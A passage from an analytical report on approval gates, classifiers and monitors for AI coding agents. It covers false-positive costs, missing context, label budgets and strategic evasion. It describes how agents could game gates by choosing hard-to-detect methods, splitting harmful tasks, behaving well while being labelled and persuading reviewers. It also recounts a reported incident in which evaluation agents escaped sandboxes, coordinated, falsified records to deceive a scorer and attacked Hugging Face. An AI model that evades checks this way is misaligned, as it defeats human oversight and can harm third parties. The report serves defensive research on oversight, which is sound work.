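| Rule gate, Beno | One tool call and technical details | Written rules with examples | 768 of 1,108 invented calls | A refusal or a question to the user | 1.3% of hazardous calls, with Jev 1.14 |
| Run monitor, OpenAI | The run as it unfolds | Not fully documented | 34 severe flags in 54,218 simulated tasks | A pause and an alert | Not published |

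The miss rates in the last column aren't comparable across gates, because each team measured misses on different dangers. Auto mode's miss rate was 81% in Ji and colleagues' test with deliberately vague requests. The second column matters more. In Pong and in Redwood's text filter, the classifier received essentially the same information the person had used to decide. But someone who refuses a coding agent's command also knows the project, the colleagues and the purpose of the task, and much of that never enters the log.

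### Identical commands with different right answers

In Pong, moving "down" from just above the forbidden zone always deserves the same label, but the same shell command can deserve different labels in different settings. Anthropic gives the example of a push, which uploads code to a server. A push is routine if the code goes to the team's private repository and a leak if it goes to a public one. The command may not show where the code will go, because developers often refer to the server by a short name, such as "origin", that the project's settings define.

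Suppose a log contains 1,000 identical push commands, and users vetoed ten of them because the repository was public. A blocker that receives only the command has to treat all 1,000 alike, so it either misses the ten or also blocks the 990 good pushes. More labels wouldn't help, because the command doesn't show whether the repository is public.

Anthropic addressed this by looking up the missing fact and passing it to the classifier. A classifier that works from written rules can use a new fact as soon as someone adds a rule about it. A trained blocker would need new labels because the old ones don't record the destination. Nobody can reliably reconstruct the destination once a repository has been moved or its settings have changed.

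### One operation, permitted and forbidden

A complete description of an action may not settle its label, because the user or organisation may have authorised the action yesterday and withdrawn permission today. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this by keeping the operation fixed and changing only the evidence of permission. Each of its 50 scenarios puts one request, such as a refund, in four contexts. The policy permits the request in two and forbids it in the other two, for instance because someone has revoked the agent's authority to issue refunds. Three security specialists labelled the 200 contexts independently, and all three agreed on 186.

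A gate that has learned always to block refunds, or always to allow them, gets exactly half of these contexts right. Qwen3Guard, a classifier that sorts text into fixed categories of harmful content, served as a control. On the 160 test contexts, it allowed all 80 permitted requests and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. It wasn't designed to judge permission, so this isn't a fault in the product, but it shows that recognising harmful content and judging permission are different skills.

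A blocker trained on vetoes would be learning to predict the right thing, but it would also need examples of the same operation both approved and refused, with the evidence that explains the different decisions. Ordinary logs contain few such pairs. Without them, the blocker can reduce its training error by learning which operations people usually refuse, and it will then wrongly block those operations when someone has permission for them.

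Jing and colleagues also found that a log of blocked actions can mislead. In one run, a small model had to return its decision in a prescribed structure, and the gate blocked any request for which it couldn't parse the model's answer. The gate blocked all 80 forbidden requests, but the model had denied only 22 of them, and the other 58 were blocked because of formatting failures. The gate also blocked 70 of the 80 permitted requests. A developer who trained a blocker on that log without separating denials from formatting failures would teach it to reproduce blocks caused by those failures.

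### Long histories

A game frame contained nearly everything the Atari blocker needed, but a language agent's state includes everything the agent has already done. Without that history, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software missed most cumulative violations. History alone wasn't enough, though. When they removed only the comparison with the user's restriction, the software caught 30 of the 80 violations instead of 69, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless requests.

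Even if a blocker receives the whole session as input, a veto marks only the step at which the overseer objected. If a user stops an agent from sending a file at step 12, the reason may be the data the agent copied at step 4 or the recipient it chose at step 11. The blocker would need many similar sessions to learn which, and coding sessions resemble each other far less than games of Pong do. Asking overseers to explain their vetoes, as Saunders and colleagues proposed, would probably help more with language agents than in Atari, because one sentence could identify the step that caused the objection.

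### No standard safe action

In Pong, the program could always send "up" instead of "down", and in Road Runner it could let through the move with the lowest danger score. Ranking moves requires a short list, but a language-model agent can write any command, so there is no complete list to rank. Even the least dangerous of several bad commands may be unacceptable.

The right substitute for a blocked command usually depends on the task. Anthropic describes an agent that had to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The right substitute was a narrower role, which would make no sense for most other blocked commands. Doing nothing isn't always safe, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

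Anthropic and OpenAI both leave the agent to find a substitute for a blocked action. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials it receives. A language agent can therefore remove part of this obstacle itself, which an Atari agent could not. However, each new attempt is another action the gate could wrongly allow.

### New agents and new tools

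The Pong blocker did transfer to agents it had never overseen, which is the best evidence that blockers can transfer well. But those agents all had the same few moves and faced the same simple danger. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, the blocker failed even on the agent it was built for after that agent's behaviour changed.

Coding agents change both in how they act and in which tools they can use. A new model version may put several commands into a script where the old one issued them separately. A deletion that users used to veto by name would then be inside a file. A user or company can also connect another server at any time, which gives the agent tools whose names and arguments appear in no stored veto. Beno used tools from 53 real servers in one set of test cases.

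### The price of a strict start

Saunders and colleagues could start with a very low threshold and raise it gradually, because a needless block wasted only one move in a game. A similar start with a language agent could interrupt a developer often. Auto mode's first stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions, so if its decisions were final, a session of 25 harmless actions would have an 89% chance of at least one needless block. Jing and colleagues warn that after repeated false denials, users may switch the gate off or grant broader permissions.

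*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) reports measurements of a strict gate whose classifier was trained on the wrong data. In the Parallax design, a separate, trusted process checks an agent's tool calls before they run. Part of the check is a small language model, fine-tuned on about 16,000 text samples to tell prompt injections from harmless writing. It was 98.8% accurate on held-out samples of the same kind.

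Fokou then sent tool calls straight to the gate, as though an attacker already controlled the agent:

| Setting | Harmful actions missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest: no type of action skips the classifier | 0 of 280 | 18 of 50 |
| Default: seven types of action skip it | 3 of 280 | 0 of 50 |

The classifier caused 14 of the 18 needless blocks by misclassifying ordinary file edits, deletions, emails and web requests as prompt injections. Its confidence was 1.00 each time, so raising the threshold, as in Atari, would not have helped. The other four blocks came from a language model that evaluates actions but isn't given the task. With only 50 legitimate actions, the 95% confidence interval for the strict setting's false-positive rate is about 24% to 50%.

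The classifier may not account for all three of the additional attacks that the strict setting caught. One was a command that lists environment variables, and shell commands follow the same path in both settings. That difference is probably due to chance variation in the reviewing model, so the classifier could account for at most two of the additional catches.

Parallax shows that near-perfect accuracy on one kind of text doesn't guarantee usable accuracy on tool calls. This is only indirect evidence about blockers trained on vetoes, because its classifier was trained on injection text. Fokou recommends retraining the classifier on agent actions, which someone would have to label. The default setting's results are also probably too favourable, because testing revealed gaps in the first version of the policy, and Fokou closed them with new rules and 17 more patterns before reporting these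 figures.

### The cost of enough vetoes

The human time needed to train the Atari blocker is *C* = *t* × ρ × *N*, where *t* is the time per decision, ρ is the number of decisions per veto, and *N* is the number of vetoes the blocker needs. The same formula can be applied to a language agent.

For *t*, the median times in Hossain and colleagues' study ranged from 16.3 seconds with a short description of the action to 38.6 seconds with a full log. OpenAI's snapshot of 720 reviews and 7 denials puts ρ at about 103. There is no measured *N* for agents, so the calculation borrows Pong's 120:

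16.3 × (720 / 7) × 120 ≈ 201,000 seconds, or 56 hours

38.6 × (720 / 7) × 120 ≈ 476,000 seconds, or 132 hours

A company could afford that, since it amounts to between one and four weeks of one person's work. But most denials don't prevent a catastrophe. The true rate of catastrophes is unknown. If it were one in 100,000 actions, about the rate at which the trained Pong agent attempted them, the cost would be very different:

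| Continuous review needed for 120 examples | 16.3 seconds per decision | 38.6 seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| One denial per 103 reviewed actions | 56 hours | 132 hours |
| One catastrophe per 100,000 actions, all reviewed | 6.2 years | 14.7 years |
| The same rate, but only the 7.2% of actions that leave the sandbox need review | 163 days | 386 days |

"Continuous" means day and night, so at 2,000 working hours a year, the middle row becomes roughly 27 to 64 years of one person's work. The last row assumes that no catastrophe can happen entirely inside the sandbox. If so, a sandbox reduces labelling time by a factor of 14, but the blocker learns nothing about harm inside it.

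These estimates assume that 120 examples are enough, that they all concern one kind of harm, and that the reviewer labels each one correctly. The first assumption is optimistic, because Pong's 120 examples all concerned the same simple move. The second leaves out the time needed to cover other kinds of harm. Agent Approve's library contained 67 rules in October 2026. A reviewer can collect examples for many of them at once, but has to continue until the rarest kind of harm has occurred often enough.

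The third assumption fails in the study that supplied the decision times, where people approved 55% of the unsafe requests when shown the short description and 32.5% when shown the full log. At those rates, reviewers would need about 14 to 22 years to collect 120 correct vetoes, instead of 6 to 15. The unsafe requests they approved would also go into the log as examples of harmless actions.

A company with many customers could avoid paying for this review time, because its users already answer prompts and could together review 12 million actions. The company would then depend on its users' labels. If users answered as Anthropic's testers did, most of their labels for dangerous commands would be wrong.

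### How much a language model already knows

The strongest reply is that a blocker for language agents can use a language model that can already work out what most commands do. The Atari network had to learn what a dangerous position looked like from labelled frames, but a developer can describe a danger to a language model in a sentence instead of collecting 120 examples of it. In Beno's study, the best models caught about 98% of hazards when given clear written rules, with no training on vetoes.

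Jing and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Two models given the written policy, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 test contexts correctly. They could do this because each context also included the request and the evidence of permission. If developers can supply all three, a prompted model removes most of the need for training examples, and the large values of ρ and *N* matter much less.

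In practice, developers often can't supply it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined among its 52 real overeager actions, auto mode's classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. If that was true of at least five of the roughly nine misses, failure to detect danger accounts for at most four of the 52 cases, or 8%. Preventing the other misses would have required a clearer statement from the user or a better reading of an unclear one, rather than better knowledge of commands.

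A prompted gate can also have a transfer problem of its own. Jing and colleagues gave three models a second test with 1,215 requests based on public examples for two access-control systems, whose own software determined the right answers:

| Model | Forbidden requests allowed | Permitted requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 of 448 | 757 of 767 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 12 of 448 | 588 of 767 |
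| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 of 448 | 656 of 767 |

Safeguard had made no mistakes when the permissions were in ordinary language, but on this test it rejected almost a quarter of the permitted requests. In one case it denied a user access to an expense she had submitted, because it missed an indirect path through the rules. The smallest model allowed more than half of the forbidden requests. Qwen3.5-27B did well on both tests, although it may have been trained on some of the public examples.

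Requiring approval from two gates, Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard, eliminated the single wrong approval but also 171 correct ones.

The gate may also change without the developer's knowledge, whereas a frozen Atari blocker gives the same answer to the same frame. Beno sent two hosted models the same requests twice, two weeks apart, and found that their recall had shifted by 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points even though the model names had not changed.

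Developers also need dangerous examples to measure how often a gate misses them. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of dangerous actions, they need about 60 representative cases without a miss. For 1%, they need about 300, which is more than the 120 that trained the Pong blocker. Collecting 300 from real work, at one catastrophe per 100,000 actions, would take 15 to 37 years of continuous review.

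Synthetic cases are the obvious remedy, and they are inexpensive to run. Beno's experiments made 1.43 million model requests for about $944. With synthetic cases, a developer can test known dangers thoroughly and repeat the test whenever a model or rule changes. But the cases contain only the dangers their author thought of, so developers still need real vetoes and audits to find the others.

A blocker trained on vetoes may work best where an agent's choices are almost as limited as in Pong, such as when it has one payment tool that always takes an amount and a recipient. Fixed rules can catch many of the dangers in such a setting. In Parallax, the first layer of fixed rules blocked 43 of the 280 harmful actions and none of the 50 legitimate ones, without any training examples.

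## Which failures recur when the agent is strategic

Most of the miss rates so far come from agents that weren't trying to get past a gate. The Road Runner agent beat its blocker by accident, without needing to know that the blocker existed. A strategic agent would know about the gate and choose its actions to get past it. It could work out which actions would probably pass from a description of the gate or a single denial, so it wouldn't need millions of frames.

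The two kinds of agent also leave different evidence. An agent that learns by trial and reward repeats whatever works, so its failure rate rises and people can investigate. A strategic agent could exploit a gap once, when it mattered most, and behave well the rest of the time.

### Average cases and chosen cases

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier *f* that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each input. Contestant starts with an input *x* and can change it to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Contestant's best response is:

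Δ(*x*) = argmax<sub>*y*</sub> [*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)]

Contestant gains 2 from being accepted instead of rejected, so it changes a rejected input whenever it can reach an accepted one for less than 2. Jury wants its decision on the changed input, *f*(Δ(*x*)), to match the correct answer for the original *x*. In one example, a school chooses students by the number of books in their homes, because children from homes with many books tend to do well. Parents who learn this can fill an attic with unread books.

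At an approval gate, *x* would be a harmful action in its most obvious form, and Δ(*x*) another way to cause the same harm. Suppose there are three ways, and the gate is much worse at recognising one of them. These figures are invented:

| | Share of harmful attempts by non-strategic agents | Gate's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 70% | 1% |
| Method B | 28% | 5% |
| Method C | 2% | 60% |

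The gate misses 3.3% of attempts overall, and a fair sample of past attempts would confirm that rate. But a strategic agent that can use method C as easily as the other methods will choose it every time, and the same gate will then miss 60% of its attempts. Redwood's text filter had the same weakness. It missed few injuries in ordinary text, but contractors could defeat it in minutes.

Jury is protected because changing an input can hurt whoever changes it. Hardt and colleagues tested this on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. A spammer can easily make a message longer, but removing a link may defeat the message's purpose. They built a classifier that accounted for how much each change would hurt the spammer, then simulated spammers' best responses to it. It outperformed a standard classifier even when spammers could make only small changes and those estimates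 were partly wrong.

This suggests that a gate should judge an action by features the agent can't change and still cause the harm, such as which data leaves the project and who receives it. Anthropic's instruction to judge a command by its effect has the same aim, although the classifier often lacks the information to follow it.

Hardt and colleagues model a strategic agent with a cost function, which sets the penalty for changing an input to get a better classification. For one broad class of cost functions, the best classifier is a threshold, raised to allow for how far the agent would change its input. At a gate, a stricter threshold would also block more harmless actions. For arbitrary cost functions, Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable, under a standard assumption. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*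 (2026) shows that even a locally optimal classifier is hard to find. Nobody has measured the cost function for an agent that replaces one shell command with another, so it is unclear which of these results applies to real gates.

Keeping the classifier secret wouldn't be a reliable defence, because information about it leaks and outsiders can learn how it works from its decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI don't attempt secrecy, and instead publish their gates' default rules and return a reason with each denial.

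### Good behaviour while people are labelling

An overseer can only veto actions that an agent proposes. If a strategic agent proposes nothing harmful while people are labelling its actions, the log will contain no example of the harm it would cause later. A blocker trained on that log learns from other agents' mistakes and overeager actions. The number of observations per catastrophe, ρ in the Atari formula for labelling time, then has no upper limit, so no amount of labelling would be enough.

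The same gap affects measurement. Suppose a log contains 100 dangerous actions, all by overeager agents, and the gate catches 83 of them. Its estimated recall on such actions is 83%. Collecting 10,000 of them would make that estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't measure recall on the actions a strategic agent was holding back. DAgger doesn't solve this, because it collects labels for the situations an agent gets into, and a strategic agent chooses those situations.

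This argument assumes the agent can tell when people are collecting labels. The Atari experiments had a clear handover after 4.5 hours, but a coding agent's gate can collect labels in any session, so an agent that behaves well whenever someone might check would have to behave well almost all the time. Developers therefore have good reason to keep labelling and auditing after deployment, and to make tests hard to distinguish from real work. Disguising tests may become harder, since GPT-6 Astra showed more awareness of possible tests than its predecessor.

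Developers can also write the harmful examples themselves, or give a language model written rules instead of training it. Neither approach needs the agent to supply examples, but the monitor's performance is still hard to measure because a strategic agent may think of attacks that the developers didn't.

### How the other failures change

The effect of a strategic agent depends partly on whether the gate learned from vetoes or works from written rules:

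| Failure | Blocker trained on vetoes | Gate with written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in training data | Worsens | Recurs as gaps in the rules or the available facts |
| Label errors | Random errors recur; predictable ones worsen | Disappears from training but can still distort tests |
| Rare positives | Worsens, because rare examples may become absent | Worsens for testing |
| Harm spread over steps | Worsens | Worsens unless the gate can connect the steps |
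| Persuasion of the reviewer | Worsens if the blocker reads the agent's prose | Worsens if the gate reads the agent's prose |

A strategic agent can deliberately look for gaps in a gate's training data. A gate built on a general-purpose language model should have fewer such gaps, but the agent may still have information about a particular action that the gate lacks. For example, auto mode's classifier doesn't receive tool output, where the agent may have read that a branch belongs to a colleague. A strategic agent could exploit that missing information, whereas an overeager one might just ignore what it had read.

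Predictable label errors are more dangerous than random ones, which are of limited use to an agent that can't see the labels. If people regularly approve scripts they don't understand, a strategic agent could anticipate that a blocker trained on their answers will approve such scripts too. If the agent proposes nothing harmful during labelling, however, people have nothing harmful to mislabel, so the log may look unusually clean while being less informative.

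Harm can build up over several steps without any plan, as with the invoice file, but a strategic agent could deliberately split a harmful task so that each step looks acceptable. Even a gate that checks a whole session can't detect a harmful task that several agents have split across their sessions.

The Atari agent could only choose moves, so it had no way to persuade its overseer. A strategic language agent would have a reason to write whatever made approval more likely. Anthropic removes the agent's prose, its most direct means of persuasion, from the classifier's input, but the agent still writes the names and comments in its code. OpenAI's reviewer also receives the prose, so it depends more on treating that prose as untrusted.

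### Why repeated denials should end a run

If a gate's misses are independent, the chance that a dangerous action gets through rises quickly with repeated attempts. The miss rates below are auto mode's results on Apollo's attacks after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and on the 52 real overeager actions:

| Miss rate per attempt | After 3 attempts | After 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 77% |
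| 17% | 43% | 98% |

Auto mode has two limits, and the limit of three denials in a row provides most of the protection, because an agent that could make 20 dangerous attempts would probably succeed at least once.

Repeated denials are also evidence that something is wrong. At auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4%, three harmless actions in a row would all be denied about once in 16 million sequences if false alarms were independent. They aren't, since an agent may retry a harmless action in much the same form. But even if each retry had a 50% chance of another false alarm, only one sequence in 1,000 would end in three denials. At a miss rate of 17%, an agent that persisted with dangerous actions would receive three denials in a row 57% of the time. Most stopped runs could still be harmless if dangerous agents are rare enough, so a person should investigate when a run is stopped.

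Assuming that the attempts are independent can overstate or understate the risk. If all three are near copies, the chance that at least one gets through may stay close to 17%. If the agent uses each denial to choose a better attempt, the risk is higher than the figure in the table. For example, if the chance of a miss is 17% on the first attempt, 30% on the second and 50% on the third, at least one will get through 71% of the time.

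Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI looks for cases in which Codex tries to game the reviewer, and ends runs after repeated denials to make this less likely. Claude Code no longer ends unattended runs this way. If agents can share their denials, stopping one agent also doesn't prevent the next from using what it learned.

### What the developers claim

Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be understood as a mechanism for protecting against model scheming", where scheming means strategically hiding intent. Their reasons are that a scheming model could make a harmful request look harmless, or cause harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never examines its actions. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for these risks, including monitoring of the model's written reasoning.

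Anthropic says that blocking a dangerous action works regardless of why the agent proposed it, even if the model is misaligned. It also argues that its classifier complements monitoring of the agent's reasoning. A model that hides its reasoning may still propose an action that breaks a rule, and the reasoning may reveal harmful intent when the actions look harmless.

These positions are compatible. Given the same command and information, the classifier's answer doesn't depend on why the agent proposed the command. But the agent's goal affects which commands it proposes. Anthropic's argument therefore supports using the same gate against a misaligned model, but not assuming that the gate will have the same miss rate. A model could also hide its intent in both its actions and its reasoning, in which case neither defence would be reliable.

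### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped the controls that isolated them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards. The evaluations show how agents can respond to a check they expect to face, although they measured hacking ability and didn't test an approval gate.

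Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated without authorisation and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They expected an automated scorer to check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, and wanted to learn how to deceive it.

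METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding a solution or useful private data, and 21 in helping other agents. The categories overlap, and METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

The agents expected a check that OpenAI hadn't used. They had inferred it from a published paper about the evaluation, and they acted on that mistaken belief about the scorer. Because the check didn't exist, they can't have learned to evade it by trial and reward, the way the Road Runner agent learned to evade its blocker.

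Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, some agents tried to conceal their behaviour. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined. In every case it saw, the agents' stated purpose was to deceive the scorer, not people. METR warns that it may have missed more sophisticated falsification.

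This is strong evidence that agents can reason about a check and act to defeat it, even when they recognise that their actions are outside the task. It is much weaker evidence that they had goals of their own, because they were trying to get a passing score on an assigned task, though in ways OpenAI didn't want. METR's findings also don't show that agents behaved well during labelling in order to cause harm later.

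The cause of the behaviour is still unknown. METR spent six days at OpenAI, and its investigation didn't cover what in training led to the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists among its lessons reward hacking, in which a model finds unintended ways to earn reward, and warns that persistence can amplify misalignment. Training may therefore have taught the models a general habit of getting around checks, which they then deliberately applied to a new check.

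If so, the line between overeager and strategic agents is less clear than the definitions suggest. A strong drive to finish its task may be enough to make an agent treat a gate as an obstacle, even without a secret long-term aim. A miss rate measured on overeager agents may therefore not hold even for more persistent agents of the same kind.

### Hard limits and sandboxes

A hard limit removes an ability whatever the agent intends, so the agent can't get past it by rewording a request or making it look more innocent. Claude Duet, for example, can't trade securities even if the user approves. However, a hard limit works only if somebody has anticipated the dangerous ability and the agent can't change the software that enforces the limit.

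Sandboxes have the same advantage, but the July incident shows that capable agents can find flaws in them. Like a classifier, a sandbox that works during ordinary use may fail against an agent looking for weaknesses. OpenAI's technical report concludes that security controls must be robust and independent of one another. An approval gate that depends on the same software as the sandbox could fail along with it.

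### Random audits as a deterrent

Random audits make it harder for an agent to know when misbehaviour is safe. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add audits to a game like Hardt's. In their basic model, audits deter someone from faking a feature if:

*p* × Δ ≥ *D*

Here *p* is the probability of detection, Δ is now what the person loses if caught, and *D* is the advantage of faking over the best honest alternative. In their example, an honest improvement costs 0.6 and a false report costs 0.2, so *D* is 0.4. The loss Δ is 2, so audits have to detect at least 20% of false reports.

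A company that audits 200 of 100,000 agent runs at random would detect a harmful run at most 0.2% of the time. To deter an agent, the penalty for getting caught would have to be at least 500 times as large as the gain from the harmful act. A person may fear a fine, but it is unclear what would count as a loss for a language model. Withdrawal from use might count if continuing to run were one of the agent's goals. But a later penalty wouldn't deter an agent that could achieve all its goals with one harmful act.

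Audits can still catch an agent they don't deter. But a small random sample would almost certainly miss a single catastrophic act, so audits are more useful against repeated harm.

Detection also helps only if people respond. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. According to METR's chronology, OpenAI began a security investigation on 5 July and paused some evaluations. It approved a restart on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

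### Separately trained monitors

A monitor can catch dangerous actions that the gate misses, provided the two don't make the same mistakes. Suppose the gate misses 17% of dangerous actions and the monitor misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both will miss 1.7%. If the gate misses everything the monitor misses, both will miss 10%. A strategic agent would look for actions that both miss, so a low combined miss rate on ordinary cases could understate how often its actions would get past both.

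Training the monitor separately and giving it different information should reduce the overlap. METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers, which is another reason not to use a copy of the agent as its reviewer. This doesn't show that a reviewing model would collude with the agent it checks, but developers should test for collusion.

The agents in the incident did little to disguise their written reasoning, so a monitor that read it could have found plenty of evidence. Developers can't count on this with every model, because some write down less of their reasoning and have more control over what they write.

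### Asking before an irreversible act

Plaut and colleagues' work on asking for help starts from the fact that small risks accumulate. If μ<sub>*t*</sub> is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step *t*, given that none has happened yet, the chance of getting through *T* steps is μ<sub>1</sub> × μ<sub>2</sub> × … × μ<sub>*T*</sub>. With a 99.99% chance at each step, an agent would get through 10,000 steps only about 37% of the time. The learner therefore has to reduce its total risk, not just its average risk per step, which it does by asking a mentor about unfamiliar situations.

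To recognise these, the learner needs what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization:

|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x′*))| ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x′*‖

Here π(*x*) is the mentor's choice in situation *x*, and *L* is a constant. Under this condition, the mentor's choice in a similar situation *x′* must be almost as safe in *x* as the mentor's choice for *x*.

The guarantee requires a learner that follows the algorithm and asks when it should. A strategic agent might not ask, so the gate would have to decide when to ask. The gate could allow or block familiar actions and send unfamiliar ones to the overseer. Plaut and colleagues don't propose this design, but their proof allows an adversary to choose each new situation after observing everything that has happened so far, if the mentor's policy comes from a sufficiently learnable class. An agent therefore couldn't break the guarantee just by proposing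 unusual actions.

A strategic agent could break the guarantee if the gate lacked the information to tell dangerous actions from safe ones, as can happen with pushes to public and private repositories. The agent would look for such cases.

Describing situations more fully also makes learning slower. In later work on irreversible environments, Plaut and colleagues bound regret, the learner's total shortfall compared with the mentor. Over *T* steps, the bound grows as *T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup> when *n* numbers describe each situation. For a million steps, ignoring constants, the bound is about 32,000 with one number and 534,000 with ten. The average shortfall per step eventually approaches zero in both cases, but with ten numbers this would take far longer than most deployments last. Regret is also measured only against the mentor, so a gate that learned from someone who approved dangerous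 commands would learn to approve them too.
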